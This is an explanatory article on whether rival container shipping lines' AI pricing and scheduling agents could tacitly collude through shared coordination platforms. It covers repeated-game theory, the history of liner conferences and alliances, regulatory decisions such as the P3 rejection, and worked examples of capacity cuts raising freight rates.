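# Tacit collusion between rival firms' AI agents on shared coordination platforms

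## What tacit collusion is and what a shared coordination platform does

Tacit collusion is a pattern in which rival firms keep prices above the competitive level by anticipating each other's reactions, without an agreement. Economists have long studied it among managers, but programs now set or recommend many prices, and some rivals share systems for planning schedules, allocating space or pooling data. If each rival hands its pricing or scheduling to an AI agent, and the agents interact week after week on a shared system, they might learn to keep prices high without being told to. Container shipping is a natural place to examine this because competing lines run ships together but sell the space separately. No public record so far shows rival carriers' autonomous agents colluding through a shared platform. The concern rests on theory, simulations and evidence from other industries.

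### Prices, profits and the word "collusion"

In this literature, the competitive price is the one that results when each firm maximises its own profit in a single round. When two firms sell identical products at the same cost, undercutting drives this price down to cost, but if customers see differences between the products, it stays above cost. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the firms' combined profit, as a single owner would. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive. In the simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the margin over cost was about 47 percent under one-round competition and roughly twice that under perfect collusion.

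To compare results across markets, the same economists place profits on a common scale, the profit gain index:

profit gain index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index value of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion. If two firms would each earn 10 under competition and 15 under monopoly, and they actually earn 13, they score 0.6. The index is easy to compute in a simulation because the researcher sets costs and demand. For a real shipping line, someone has to estimate the competitive and monopoly profits, and an error in either changes the score.

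Explicit collusion means that rivals keep prices up by agreeing to do so. It is still explicit collusion when software carries out the agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices up without an agreement, and they need not communicate. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, suggest that lawyers might better call it "tacit coordination", since it need not be collusion in the legal sense.

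Researchers disagree about how much the word "collusion" should cover. Calvano and colleagues reserve it for cases where a scheme of reward and punishment makes it unprofitable for each firm to cut its price, so a high price alone does not prove collusion. They point to an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Those programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory of past moves and could not have punished anyone. The restriction was larger in those cases, which looks more like a failure to learn than like collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome, and cites the argument that customers suffer from the price whatever produced it. The harm is the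 same, but prices sustained by the threat of retaliation call for different remedies than prices caused by poor learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that tests that look for punishment can miss the second kind altogether. The narrower sense is therefore more useful for tacit collusion, and "supracompetitive pricing" already covers the other cases.

### Why repetition can hold up a high price

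For example, two shipping lines might serve the same route and each quote a rate every week. If they compete, each earns 10. If both quote a high rate, each earns 15. If one undercuts while the other keeps its rate high, it takes the other's customers and earns 22. If there were only one week, both lines would undercut in the hope of earning 22 rather than 15, and both would end up with 10.

Now let the weeks continue without a known end, and suppose each line follows a simple rule: quote high as long as the other does, and after any undercutting go back to competing for good. A line that considers undercutting must weigh 22 this week and 10 in every later week against 15 in every week. How that comes out depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, between 0 and 1. Staying high pays if

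15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 22 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, and so

δ ≥ (22 − 15) / (22 − 10) = 7/12, or about 0.58.

The numerator is the extra profit a line makes in the week it cheats, and the denominator is its profit from cheating minus its profit under punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for firms that sell identical products at equal cost. For n firms it is 1 − 1/n, which gives 0.5 for two firms and 0.67 for three. The threshold rises with the number of firms because each one gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and can take more from its rivals by cheating.

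A threshold of 0.58 is very low for a weekly decision. It corresponds to an interest rate of about 71 percent a week, and any solvent company is more patient than that, so impatience does not protect shippers (the companies whose cargo the lines carry). Much depends on how soon the other line finds out and reacts. If a line can earn 22 for four weeks before its rival responds, the threshold rises to the fourth root of 7/12, about 0.87. If the response takes a quarter of a year, the threshold is about 0.96. A rival also cannot always tell whether it has been undercut. In one model from Ivaldi and colleagues, each firm sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance, so a week without sales may mean either bad luck or a secret price cut. The firms have to start a price war after every such week, or cheating would go unpunished, and if demand vanishes more than half the time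 they cannot sustain the high price at all. New entrants also weaken the threat of retaliation, since they would reduce future profits anyway. Predictable seasons weaken it too, because at the peak a line gains most from undercutting and risks only the smaller profits of leaner months.

Firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A return to ordinary competition easily meets that test but may hurt too little. Harsher retaliation costs the punisher money too. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted company's ships.

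A larger gap in the theory is that the condition δ ≥ 0.58 establishes only that two lines could sustain the high rate, not whether they would ever reach it. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economics offers little explanation of how an industry settles on one of many possible outcomes. Two managers who never speak may stay at 10 indefinitely. Learning software matters here because it can try far more prices than a manager would, and in Calvano and colleagues' simulations it reached high prices.

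### What the agents and the platform do

A pricing agent is software that sets or recommends a firm's prices with little or no human input. For a container line, it might quote a rate for shipping a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam next week, based on how full the ship is and what the customer has paid before. A scheduling agent decides when and where the ships run and how much capacity they offer, including which ports to call at, how fast to sail, and whether to cancel a voyage. It doesn't set rates, but it can raise them by reducing capacity, which leaves less space for the same amount of cargo.

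A coordination platform is a system through which rivals share data, allocate slots or plan the joint use of infrastructure. Much of this is routine. Two shipping lines that load containers on the same ship must know how many each will bring. But a platform can perform four functions, and each bears on a different part of the example of the two lines.

The first is collecting data. Each member feeds in bookings, planned sailings or rates, and gets some of the pooled data back. The UK authority treats information as competitively sensitive if it reduces competitive uncertainty in the market and could influence other businesses' strategy. Planned capacity and future rates would most obviously qualify. With such data, a line no longer has to guess what its rival is about to do, which helps with the problem the theory leaves open of how to get from 10 to 15.

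Allocating capacity can reduce the 22 a week that a line earns by undercutting, because undercutting is profitable only if the line has room for the customers it wins. Suppose the joint schedule leaves so few spare slots that undercutting brings in only 18 a week. The threshold then drops from 0.58 to (18 − 15)/(18 − 10), or 0.375. Scarce space also makes collusion harder to sustain in one respect, because a line with full ships cannot punish a rival by flooding the route. But if the joint schedule restricts capacity enough, rates rise even without a threat of punishment.

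When the platform recommends prices, one program advises both lines, so they may stop weighing 15 against 22 separately. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), a US group that campaigns for stricter competition enforcement, calls this arrangement an "algorithmic cartel manager," where a shared pricing algorithm takes in each competitor's information and sets the pricing rules. The broader term is hub-and-spoke collusion, in which rivals coordinate through a common third party, such as a software vendor.

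The last function is revealing departures from a pattern. A line can use collected data to predict what its rival will do, but this function lets it see what the rival has just done. If a dashboard shows within a day that a partner added a sailing or cut a rate, the four weeks at 22 shrink to almost nothing, even if no one designed the dashboard for that purpose.

Agents could also collude without a platform. In one scenario that the CMA takes from the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke, algorithms react predictably to market events and so soften competition. In another, advanced systems learn to coordinate simply because their goal is profit. A platform can make collusion more or less likely, depending on which of the four functions it performs.

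### Container shipping and its present use of AI

Container lines carry standard boxes on fixed routes. Most of the large lines belong to shipping alliances, whose members share vessels and schedules but each sell space and set rates for themselves, which the law allows within limits. They share ships by the slot, the space for one container. Hapag-Lloyd's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its Gemini Cooperation with Maersk, in operation since February 2025, as a network of 57 services and about 340 ships. The partners also revise the network together, as Hapag-Lloyd's *Gemini network 2026* (2026) announced for the year from April. Lines can cut capacity at short notice by cancelling scheduled voyages or port calls, known as blank sailings. These became standard practice within alliances in the years before the pandemic, according to a Journal of Commerce column republished by S&P Global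 (2025). The same column cites the data firm Alphaliner's figure that the ten largest carriers control over 84 percent of tonnage. That share may grow, since Hapag-Lloyd, the fifth largest, agreed in February 2026 to buy the tenth largest, ZIM, for $4.2 billion, subject to approval by regulators and ZIM's shareholders.

Most of what is known about these companies' use of AI comes from their own statements. According to a page by the business school IMD, Maersk uses machine learning for vessel routing and network design. Hapag-Lloyd has a system that predicts vessel schedules across 120 services and 1,200 port-to-port routes, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Hapag-Lloyd improved schedule reliability with ML-powered vessel schedule predictions*. That system forecasts schedules but does not decide where ships go. Google claims its network-design tool can double a container line's profit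 and move 13 percent more containers with 15 percent fewer vessels. S&P Global repeats those figures without naming a carrier that achieved them.

The French carrier CMA CGM (unrelated to the UK authority) says the most publicly about pricing and booking. Transport & Logistics ME's *CMA CGM Group Deploys AI Across Shipping and Logistics Operations* (2026) relays the company's account of "smart booking and smart pricing", models that forecast demand, and MAIA, a platform for building AI agents. MAIA's rollout to nearly 80,000 employees was to begin in June 2026. It is unclear from the account whether a person approves the rates. People do approve them in the method that Ship Technology's *Cargo pricing and machine learning* recommends to carriers, in which human analysts work from rates the software proposes. Transport Journal's *Geodis gains faster rate access* reports that Hapag-Lloyd has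 connected its pricing platform directly to the rate database of Geodis, a freight forwarder. The link automatically sends contracted rates to Geodis, which is a customer rather than a rival.

Most of the rest is office work. Asked for digital successes in Horváth's *Interview with Donya-Florence Amer and Florian Heinemann, Hapag-Lloyd*, Heinemann, who heads Hapag-Lloyd's AI unit, named a staff assistant, the sorting of customer inquiries, and forecasts for container repairs and empty containers. Maersk mentioned AI in connection with productivity when it announced 1,000 job cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Maersk Sees Solid Demand, Capacity Overhang Risks* (2026).

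Rival agents are still far from acting autonomously on one platform, though people in the industry can describe how it might happen. Tirschwell (2026), in *What AI will and won't do*, finds that carriers still make capacity decisions slowly, with partial automation and little connection between decisions. He also thinks it is easy to imagine a single AI engine that receives all of a carrier's data and runs the network for maximum profit. A founder told him this was "very viable", but that founder sells AI agents to supply chain companies. Deloitte's *Driving AI Value Creation in Container Shipping* (2026) places the "agentic ocean carrier" at the top of a five-level scale, as a target, and observes that many AI pilots still struggle to deliver lasting results.

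*When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations*, by two IBM consultants, Roy and Das (2026), comes closest to a plan for a place where rival carriers' agents meet. They propose a neutral marketplace in which a shipper's agent calls every carrier's quotation agent at once and ranks the offers. They present it as a later step that cannot work until shippers and carriers both have agents worth connecting. The marketplace is meant to increase competition, and it may well do so. They acknowledge that it would also put each carrier's price next to its rivals' on every shipment. If the carriers' agents could see those prices too, they could easily detect undercutting.

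## How shipping lines have been allowed to cooperate, from conferences to alliances

From the 1870s, groups of shipping lines known as conferences openly agreed on rates for each route, and for about a century competition law mostly allowed this. Europe has since banned the practice, and changes in American law have made it hard to sustain. Meanwhile, lines have coordinated their ships' schedules much more closely, usually with regulators' permission.

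### Conferences

The first conference began in the Calcutta trade in 1875, according to *Cooperation Between Liner Shipping Operators Under EU and Chinese Competition Law* (Ji, 2022). A conference issued a tariff with a rate for every kind of cargo and hired agencies to check that members charged those rates. Some conferences also limited each member's cargo or sailings, or pooled revenue. Closed conferences could turn away new members, which made it easier to control a route.

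This was explicit collusion, and it solved problems that two lines without an agreement would have to solve by trial and error. Every member knew which high rate to aim for from the tariff. Inspections exposed secret discounts, and quotas kept any one member from taking much of the others' cargo.

The lines defended conferences by pointing to their own costs. A ship on a fixed schedule costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, and an unsold slot is worth nothing once the ship has left port. A line with space to fill will therefore take almost any rate that covers the cost of handling the extra cargo. If every line does this, none recovers the cost of its ships. Critics replied that shipping is no different from other industries that have to compete, but legislators on both sides of the Atlantic accepted the lines' argument.

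### The US exemption for filed agreements

Douglas (2026), in *Prepared Statement of Erika M. Douglas*, traces the American antitrust exemption for shipping lines to a congressional inquiry of 1914, the Alexander Report. Douglas, a law professor at Temple University, was testifying to a House subcommittee in favour of repealing the exemption. The inquiry found that conferences were flagrantly violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but advised Congress to let the lines cooperate under government supervision, for fear that open competition would ruin the industry. Congress followed this advice in the Shipping Act of 1916, which exempted lines' agreements from antitrust law once the shipping regulator had approved them.

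Regulators supervised conferences lightly. An analyst who joined the present regulator, the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), in 1961 recalled that reviewers at the time looked only for "grammar and punctuation". The FMC's predecessor had endorsed an agreement that let 17 conference members act together to exclude the only independent line left on certain routes.

In 1984 Congress, tired of delays at the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), took away its power to reject agreements as anticompetitive. A new agreement now takes effect automatically after 45 days. If the FMC asks for more information, it has up to 45 days after the lines answer to review the agreement. To stop an agreement, before or after it takes effect, the FMC must persuade a federal court that the agreement is likely to reduce competition and thereby unreasonably raise transport costs or unreasonably cut service. The FMC's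 *Gemini Cooperation Agreement to Take Effect* (2024) calls such an injunction its "exclusive remedy".

The exemption is wide. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Order on Investigation* (2026) lists seven kinds of agreement that lines must file, starting with agreements to "discuss, fix, or regulate transportation rates". Others cover dividing traffic or revenue, allotting ports, regulating the number of voyages or the volume of cargo, and "cooperative working arrangements". In principle, lines serving the United States could still agree rates with immunity if they filed the agreement. Operating such an agreement without filing it violates the Shipping Act.

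Rate-fixing became harder after amendments in 1998 made it much easier for a shipper to sign its own contract with a line and keep the terms confidential. A line could now undercut its rivals without their finding out. The lines replaced fixed rates with "voluntary guidelines" and exchanges of information, and the agreements they file today often concern shared ships. A system that let rivals' agents see each other's contract rates would undo much of the 1998 reform's effect.

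Congress amended the Act again in 2022, after rates surged during the pandemic. It added competition to the Act's stated purposes and restricted unreasonable refusals to carry cargo, but it kept the exemption.

### Europe withdraws its exemptions

The European Union had exempted conferences since 1986. According to Ji, that exemption ended on 18 October 2008. A separate exemption remained for consortia, in which lines run a joint service without setting rates together. Alliances are the most closely integrated kind of consortium.

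The consortia exemption expired on 25 April 2024. The European Commission's *Expiry of Commission Regulation (EC) No 906/2009 of 28 September 2009* (2023) explains why it was not renewed. The Commission had wanted the exemption to help smaller lines work together and compete with the large ones. By 2020 few consortia qualified, and each of those included a top-five line that also belonged to a non-exempt consortium on the same route. The lines said they chose their partnerships for commercial reasons, and none named the exemption as a factor.

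The European Commission was less sure whether consortia benefit customers. It could not observe what would have happened without them, and freight rates had swung too much to isolate their effect. Officials doubted that lines would pass on any savings, because neither demand nor supply in liner shipping responds much to price. Customers acknowledged that consortia had brought lower unit costs and faster transit on long routes, but complained that the cost of entering the market had become prohibitive and that services no longer differed.

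The lines had lobbied to keep the exemption. The World Shipping Council, their trade association, called it essential in *European Commission Evaluation of the Consortia Block Exemption Regulation* and saw "no downside" for competition. It argued that the exemption improved connections between countries, helped exporters and contributed to climate goals. It also warned that trade could suffer if Europe departed from its trading partners, most of which had similar rules. The European Commission did not accept the climate argument, because binding rules already require the industry to cut emissions. It also found that the number of countries with direct connections to each other had continued to fall.

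Since the exemption expired, lines have assessed their own agreements under the competition rules that apply to every industry, according to EUbusiness. The expiry did not make alliances illegal, and two of today's three began operating less than a year later. This fits the lines' own evidence that the exemption had little influence on their decisions.

### The P3 Network

In June 2013 the world's three largest container lines, Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM, announced the P3 Network, a plan to run their ships together between Asia and Europe and across the Pacific and the Atlantic. The network would start with 255 ships on 29 loops, or fixed circuits of ports (Maersk, 2013). A joint centre would operate the ships, while each line would keep its own sales, marketing and customer service. The P3 Network never began operating, but it is the closest precedent for a single system that schedules rivals'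 ships.

Under the contract for the US routes, the *P3 Network Vessel Sharing Agreement* on the Federal Maritime Commission's register, the three lines would own the centre in proportion to their shares of capacity. The centre would maintain the schedules they had agreed, allocate slots and settle accounts, and every ship's captain would have to follow its instructions. It could cancel a sailing on its own authority if it expected the ships' loads to fall below a threshold set by the lines, as long as the cut was proportionate to the expected fall in demand.

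Adding a ship at short notice was harder. The centre could propose one, but any line could block it by objecting in writing on agreed grounds. The other two could then run the extra ship only outside the network and at their own expense. The lines had more freedom over longer-term changes. Each could ask for a larger or smaller share of the slots, and a line that got less than it asked for could look for the rest on other ships, provided it was contributing its share of vessels.

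The contract also limited what the lines could learn about each other. A line that wanted to buy or sell slots told the centre, which removed the line's name, added up the offers and sent the total to all three lines. Proposed changes in capacity went to the lines' management committee in the same form. The lines were not to share customers' names or prices with each other, except where a particular shipment required a name.

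With only three members, this anonymity hid little. If the centre reported 500 spare slots and Maersk had offered 200 of them, Maersk would know that MSC and CMA CGM had 300 between them. The centre would know which line had made each request. The lines could also choose the centre's performance indicators. If a scheduling agent did the centre's work, its designers might well train it to maximise those indicators, so it would matter a great deal whether they measured punctuality or revenue per slot.

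The US Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) let P3 proceed in March 2014. Its *Commission Statement on the P3 Agreement* (2014) says the network was not likely "at that time" to reduce competition enough to cause an unreasonable increase in costs or cut in service. The FMC planned to require specially designed monitoring reports. Its chairman, Mario Cordero, thought larger ships could reduce costs and emissions, but the FMC had to weigh those possible savings against the concentration of decisions about ports, schedules and capacity. On 3 June the European Commission told the lines that it would not investigate, according to CMA CGM's *P3 Network will not be implemented* (2014).

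Two weeks later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) prohibited the network, and the lines abandoned it. The ministry reviewed P3 as a merger and called it a "compact association", different in kind from the looser alliances of the time (MOFCOM, 2014). In those alliances, committees of members coordinated operations, each line paid for its own ships, and the members discussed whether to cancel a sailing. In P3 the centre would have managed the ships day to day, pooled the voyage costs, disposed of unused space and cancelled sailings itself.

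MOFCOM also relied on market shares. The three lines held 20.6, 15.2 and 10.9 percent of capacity between Asia and Europe, or 46.7 percent together. MOFCOM calculated that P3 would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that sums the squares of firms' percentage shares, from about 890 to 2,240. The increase comes from counting the three lines as a single firm, since squaring 46.7 gives about 1,400 more than squaring the three shares separately and adding them. Counting them this way is close to accurate for scheduling, because one centre would have run all the ships, but for pricing it assumes that joint scheduling would have ended competition between three separate sales departments, which was the point in dispute.

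The American and Chinese decisions conflict less than they seem to. The FMC looked at the Pacific and Atlantic routes because it has no jurisdiction over the Asia–Europe route. MOFCOM concentrated on that route and considered the Pacific market relatively fragmented. The burden of proof also differed. To block P3, the FMC would have had to convince a court that harm was likely, whereas MOFCOM could prohibit the alliance because the lines had not proved that its benefits outweighed the harm. The clearer disagreement was between MOFCOM and the European Commission, which had authority over the Asia–Europe route but chose not to act.

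### What today's alliances decide together

Three alliances now share most of the main east–west routes. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd form Gemini, and CMA CGM, COSCO, OOCL and Evergreen form the OCEAN Alliance. ONE, HMM and Yang Ming form the Premier Alliance, which took effect on 9 February 2025 for five years and includes a separate agreement with MSC, according to PortCalls' *The Premier Alliance agreement takes effect* (2025). MSC, the largest line, otherwise operates mostly on its own.

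Douglas cites an FMC estimate that three alliances carry 89 to 95 percent of US imports and exports across the Atlantic and Pacific, and contrasts it with about 30 percent for the leading three between 1996 and 2011. This comparison overstates the change, because the older figure covers global shipping. The newer figure, from the FMC's report for fiscal 2024, also predates the end of MSC's alliance with Maersk. Concentration has still clearly increased, through mergers as well as alliances, and Hapag-Lloyd's agreement to buy ZIM continues that trend.

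*The OCEAN Alliance Agreement*, the members' contract on the Federal Maritime Commission's register, shows how much an alliance can decide jointly. The members may agree on the number, size and speed of ships, the ports and their order, the frequency of sailings and each member's share of the slots. They may cancel sailings whenever they expect the ships to be emptier than an agreed threshold, and compensate one another for doing so. Without amending the contract, they can offer anything from 130,000 to 250,000 TEU (spaces for a twenty-foot container) a week on the US routes. They could therefore cut capacity from the top of that range to the bottom, by almost half, without a new filing.

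A member that wants to start its own service on a route the alliance already serves must first offer its partners space on that service, unless they all agree to bring it into the alliance. The partners therefore learn of the new capacity before they have to compete with it.

Each member sets its own prices, has its own sales, pricing and marketing departments, and issues its own shipping documents. The contract does not authorize members to exchange freight rates, confidential contract terms, customer lists, marketing plans or bids. It does let them exchange forecasts of supply and demand, expected use of ships, plans to move ships between routes, and market shares, which they may use to plan future capacity together. P3's rules would have removed names from much of the capacity data, but the OCEAN contract has no such general rule.

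The OCEAN members are also allowed to develop data systems together, as long as these exclude sensitive information. Their coordination centre monitors the network and updates schedules, but the members vote on larger decisions, and the most important ones must be unanimous. If they handed those decisions to a shared scheduling agent, the alliance would look more like the "compact association" that MOFCOM rejected.

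The contract dates from 2016 but is still current on these points. The Federal Maritime Commission's list of amendments shows seven changes since then, all to the contract's members, geographical scope or duration. It now runs to March 2032. The alliance has grown, and for 2026 it planned 394 ships on 41 services worldwide, according to a CMA CGM announcement carried by Air Freight News. India Seatrade News describes similar powers in the Premier Alliance, whose members can swap space and agree on the size and number of ships.

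Gemini has gone furthest in dividing the work. The US Department of Justice (2024), which asked the FMC to scrutinise the agreement, noted that Maersk alone runs the shuttle services that link smaller ports to the main network. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd each need the other's consent to charter slots to an outside line. They may agree on the ships they use, the ports they serve and when they add or withdraw ships. The department warned that joint decisions based on such information would make it easier to collude "either explicitly or implicitly" by restricting capacity.

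Gemini has been compared with an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue, which jointly decided who would fly which routes and how often. A federal court found in 2023 that the airlines had violated the Sherman Act. Gemini's members do not face that risk on US routes because their agreement is exempt from the Act. The agreement took effect on 9 September 2024, after the Federal Maritime Commission decided not to seek an injunction. The Commission's register entry for the *Gemini Cooperation Agreement* (2024) also records a small change in March 2026 to when the partners discuss seasonal blank (cancelled) sailings.

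### The World Shipping Council order and shared data

On 6 March 2026 the FMC limited what lines can discuss under the exemption. The World Shipping Council, whose members operate about 90 percent of liner services, had been a trade association for some 20 years when it filed an agreement in 2020. The agreement gave members immunity while they exchanged information and formed common positions on seven topics. It did not authorise them to discuss ship capacity or the terms they offered customers. Members had also begun to use the agreement for shared tools, and a 2023 amendment let the Council develop software to screen cargo for dangerous goods.

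The FMC ruled that the topics of competition law, international agreements and trade association work did not belong in a filed agreement, and ordered them cancelled after 60 days. It considered environmental and safety matters likely to qualify, but told the Council to file a narrower agreement and justify what remained. Once a topic is cancelled, members lose their immunity from ordinary antitrust law when they discuss it, though the cancellation itself does not forbid the discussion.

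Infrastructure and information technology fell in between. Information technology included customs requirements and data submission. The FMC wrote that such activities "may fall within the proper bounds" of a filed agreement, although they seemed to consist of high-level work on best practices. *FMC Draws a Line on Carrier Coordination* (Nolan, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary, reports "serious doubts", which is a little stronger than the FMC's own words.

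The FMC relied on *FMC v. Seatrain Lines*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision which held that a "cooperative working arrangement" is exempt only if it resembles the other agreements on the statutory list, which concern the practical business of carrying cargo. Oddly, this means that lines may lose their immunity when they agree a common position on data standards, but have a much better claim to it when they share a system that schedules their ships, because scheduling is plainly operational.

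### The argument over the US exemption

Douglas wants Congress to repeal the exemption so that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission can apply general antitrust law. She considers the old argument about overcapacity circular, because once lines had agreed on rates, they competed by sailing more often, and the extra ships created the spare capacity that the lines then cited to justify the agreements. She adds that no major US-owned line remains to protect, and that Europe has given up its own exemption.

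She also criticises the FMC's enforcement. The FMC has had the power to challenge agreements in court for more than forty years but has never used it against an ocean carrier. It lost its only reported case, brought in 2008 over trucking programmes at Californian ports. The Department of Justice also regards monitoring as inadequate, and cites a conspiracy among carriers of cars and other wheeled cargo that led to more than $255 million in criminal fines. That conspiracy did not involve the container alliances.

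Defenders of the system say the lack of lawsuits may mean that the agreements have done no harm. In an investigation completed in 2022, the FMC found vigorous competition between container lines and did not consider the Pacific market concentrated. The FMC might also be getting lines to change their agreements without going to court. Douglas replies that outsiders can hardly tell, because the FMC publishes no guidelines on how it analyses agreements and little about the results. She asks Congress to at least require more disclosure if it will not repeal the exemption. She does not claim to have shown that the lines are breaking the law.

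In *Commissioner Maffei's statement on the Ocean Alliance vote*, Maffei (2016) supported the alliance because he expected new capabilities and cost savings with few negative consequences. Bentzel and Vekich were more guarded when Gemini took effect. In *Statement of Commissioners Carl W. Bentzel and Max M. Vekich*, they pointed out that the FMC cannot block an agreement on its own authority, and that letting one take effect does not mean endorsing it.

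Efficiency is a good reason to let lines share ships but a weaker reason to exempt them from antitrust law, since alliances have continued in Europe without a special exemption. Their survival is weak evidence about rates, however, and the airline case would give American lines' lawyers reason to worry about repeal. A court might accept that two lines can share a ship but still object to their deciding together which of them serves a port.

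The outcome would also matter for shared scheduling agents. If the members of an alliance with an agreement filed in the United States let a shared agent cancel sailings within the limits of that agreement, the exemption would probably cover them, and only the FMC could ask a court to intervene. On a route between Asia and Europe, the same agent would have to comply with general competition law from the start.

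## How a joint schedule can raise prices without any exchange about price

Alliance contracts bar members from exchanging freight rates but let them decide together how many ships sail, which is enough to raise rates. If the partners plan fewer sailings, or add them more slowly than cargo grows, shippers compete for scarcer space, and each partner sells its share at the higher market price. The partners openly agree on capacity, usually with a regulator's permission, so this is not tacit collusion in the strict sense, although shippers still pay more.

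### A worked example

Suppose three lines serve a route and each decides how much space to offer. They fill their ships, so the price settles wherever shippers take all the space. That price is 150 minus the total quantity, and each unit of space costs 30 to provide. A line's profit is then

(150 − total quantity − 30) × own quantity

A line that takes the other lines' quantities as given earns most by offering half of (120 − the others' combined quantity). If the other two offer 30 each, that is half of 60, or 30. All three therefore offer 30, the total is 90, the price is 60, and each line earns 30 × 30 = 900.

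If two of the lines plan their space together, the same rule applies with two decision-makers instead of three. The pair offers 40 in total, and the outsider also offers 40. Total space falls to 80 because the partners have withdrawn 20 units and the outsider has replaced only half of them, and the price rises to 70.

Adding a sailing of 10 units would bring the total to 90 and lower the price from 70 to 60. The sailing would earn 300 above its cost, but each line would earn 10 less on every other unit it sells. A line with 20 other units would lose 200 on them, so on its own it would run the ship and gain 100. The pair has 40 other units and would lose 400, so it cancels the sailing even though it would have covered its costs.

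Each partner is therefore tempted to run the extra ship for itself. In tacit collusion, fear of retaliation has to deter this, but in an alliance the contract can deter it instead. For instance, members of the OCEAN Alliance must offer their partners space on a new competing service before starting it.

### Why cost savings matter

If sharing ships saves no money, it lowers each partner's profit from 900 to 800 and raises the outsider's to 1,600. Sharing normally does save money, however, and the outcome depends on how much.

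| | Three separate lines | Joint plan, pair's unit cost 30 | Joint plan, pair's unit cost 20 | Joint plan, pair's unit cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total space | 90 | 80 | 83.3 | 90 |
| Price | 60 | 70 | 66.7 | 60 |
| Profit of each partner | 900 | 800 | 1,089 | 1,800 |
| Profit of the outsider | 900 | 1,600 | 1,344 | 900 |

The pair earns more than it did before the alliance once its unit cost falls below about 26.4, a saving of 12 percent. The price returns to 60 only if that cost falls to zero. Between those two costs, the alliance is more efficient and more profitable for the lines, but shippers pay more than before. A regulator who finds real savings therefore knows why the lines wanted the alliance, but still has to check whether customers gain from it.

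The required saving is so large because the example has only three lines. When two equal lines join, their unit cost must fall by as much as their original margin over cost, here 30. With ten lines on the route, the margin and the required saving would both be about 11. *Do Shipping Alliances Affect Freight Rates?* (Li, Wan and Yang, 2024) cites the more general result that the required saving depends on the partners' market shares and on how strongly demand responds to price.

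Lines may keep joining alliances even if alliances save little money, because they can earn more when the other lines form alliances too. Joining would imply large savings only if the other lines stayed separate. Suppose four separate lines on the same route charge 54 and earn 576 each. If they form two pairs, the price rises to 70 and each line earns 800, with no savings. The actual industry is closer to the two-pair case. In 2018 the three alliances of the time ran around 95 percent of ship capacity on the main east–west routes, according to *The Impact of Alliances in Container Shipping* (2018) by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body that studies transport policy.

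### Blank sailings and slower growth

The quickest way for a shipping line to reduce space is to cancel a voyage, which is called a blank sailing. The line can still carry its customers' cargo on a partner's ship, and each alliance has a common cost model for pricing those slots, according to the International Transport Forum.

UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists blank sailings among the tools shipping lines use against overcapacity, along with rerouting, slower speeds and idling ships. Slower speeds cut capacity because each ship completes fewer round trips a year. Over longer periods, lines can order fewer ships or scrap more of them.

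Lines cancel many sailings for ordinary reasons. If factories close for a holiday, any line would rather save the fuel than send a ship out half empty. A cancellation is suspicious when, as in the example, the ship would have covered its costs but lowered the rate on the partners' other ships. An outside observer can't tell the two kinds apart, because both appear only as a ship that did not sail. Comparing cancellations with rates over time doesn't help much either. Lines cancel most when demand is weak, so many cancellations may coincide with low rates even if each one keeps rates higher than they would otherwise be.

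### What scheduling agents would change

An agent that plans sailings for an alliance could update the schedule much more often than committees do. Suppose demand alternates between weak weeks, when the price is 120 minus total space, and strong weeks, when it is 180 minus total space. If the pair and the outsider keep offering a total of 80 units, the price alternates between 40 and 100. If both can adjust every week, they offer a total of 60 units in weak weeks and 100 in strong ones, and the price alternates between 60 and 80. The average price is 70 either way, so in this example speed alone makes rates steadier but does not raise them on average.

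But cancelling a voyage is easier than finding a spare ship. If the lines can cut capacity to 60 in weak weeks but have no ships to raise it above 80 in strong ones, the price alternates between 60 and 100 and averages 80. Shippers still pay the high price in strong weeks but no longer get such a low one in weak weeks. Agents that speed up cancellations more than they speed up extra sailings would therefore raise rates even without joint planning.

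Matching space to cargo more closely also saves fuel per container, because fewer slots are empty, but it can preserve an existing restriction on capacity without anyone asking for that. The agent would probably estimate demand from past bookings, which depend on price. Suppose shippers book 80 units at a price of 70. If the agent treats 80 units as total demand and schedules only enough space for them, it will never test whether shippers would book 90 at a lower price.

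The choice of objective matters most. If designers score the agent on the alliance's combined profit, it will cancel the 10-unit sailing for the same reason the pair did. It does not have to learn how rivals react, unlike the separately run language models that researchers have tested in quantity-setting games. Scoring the agent on how full the ships are also rewards cutting sailings. An agent that counted each line's profit separately, and let a line add a ship whenever doing so would raise that line's profit, would move the total back towards 90.

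People can already make all of these choices, and the agent would mainly make them more consistently. Using an agent could also leave better evidence, because its objective is in its code, where a regulator could read it, whereas a committee may never write down why it cancelled a voyage.

### Freight rates before the pandemic

The most direct test of whether alliances raise rates suggests that they do not. Li and colleagues studied nine routes from China each month from 2015 to 2020. Lines do not publish capacity by route, so the researchers reconstructed it from the position signals of 2,839 ships, matched to operators and alliances. They calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each route, treating each alliance as a single firm, and compared it with a Chinese index of export freight rates that covers both long-term contracts and the spot market for last-minute cargo.

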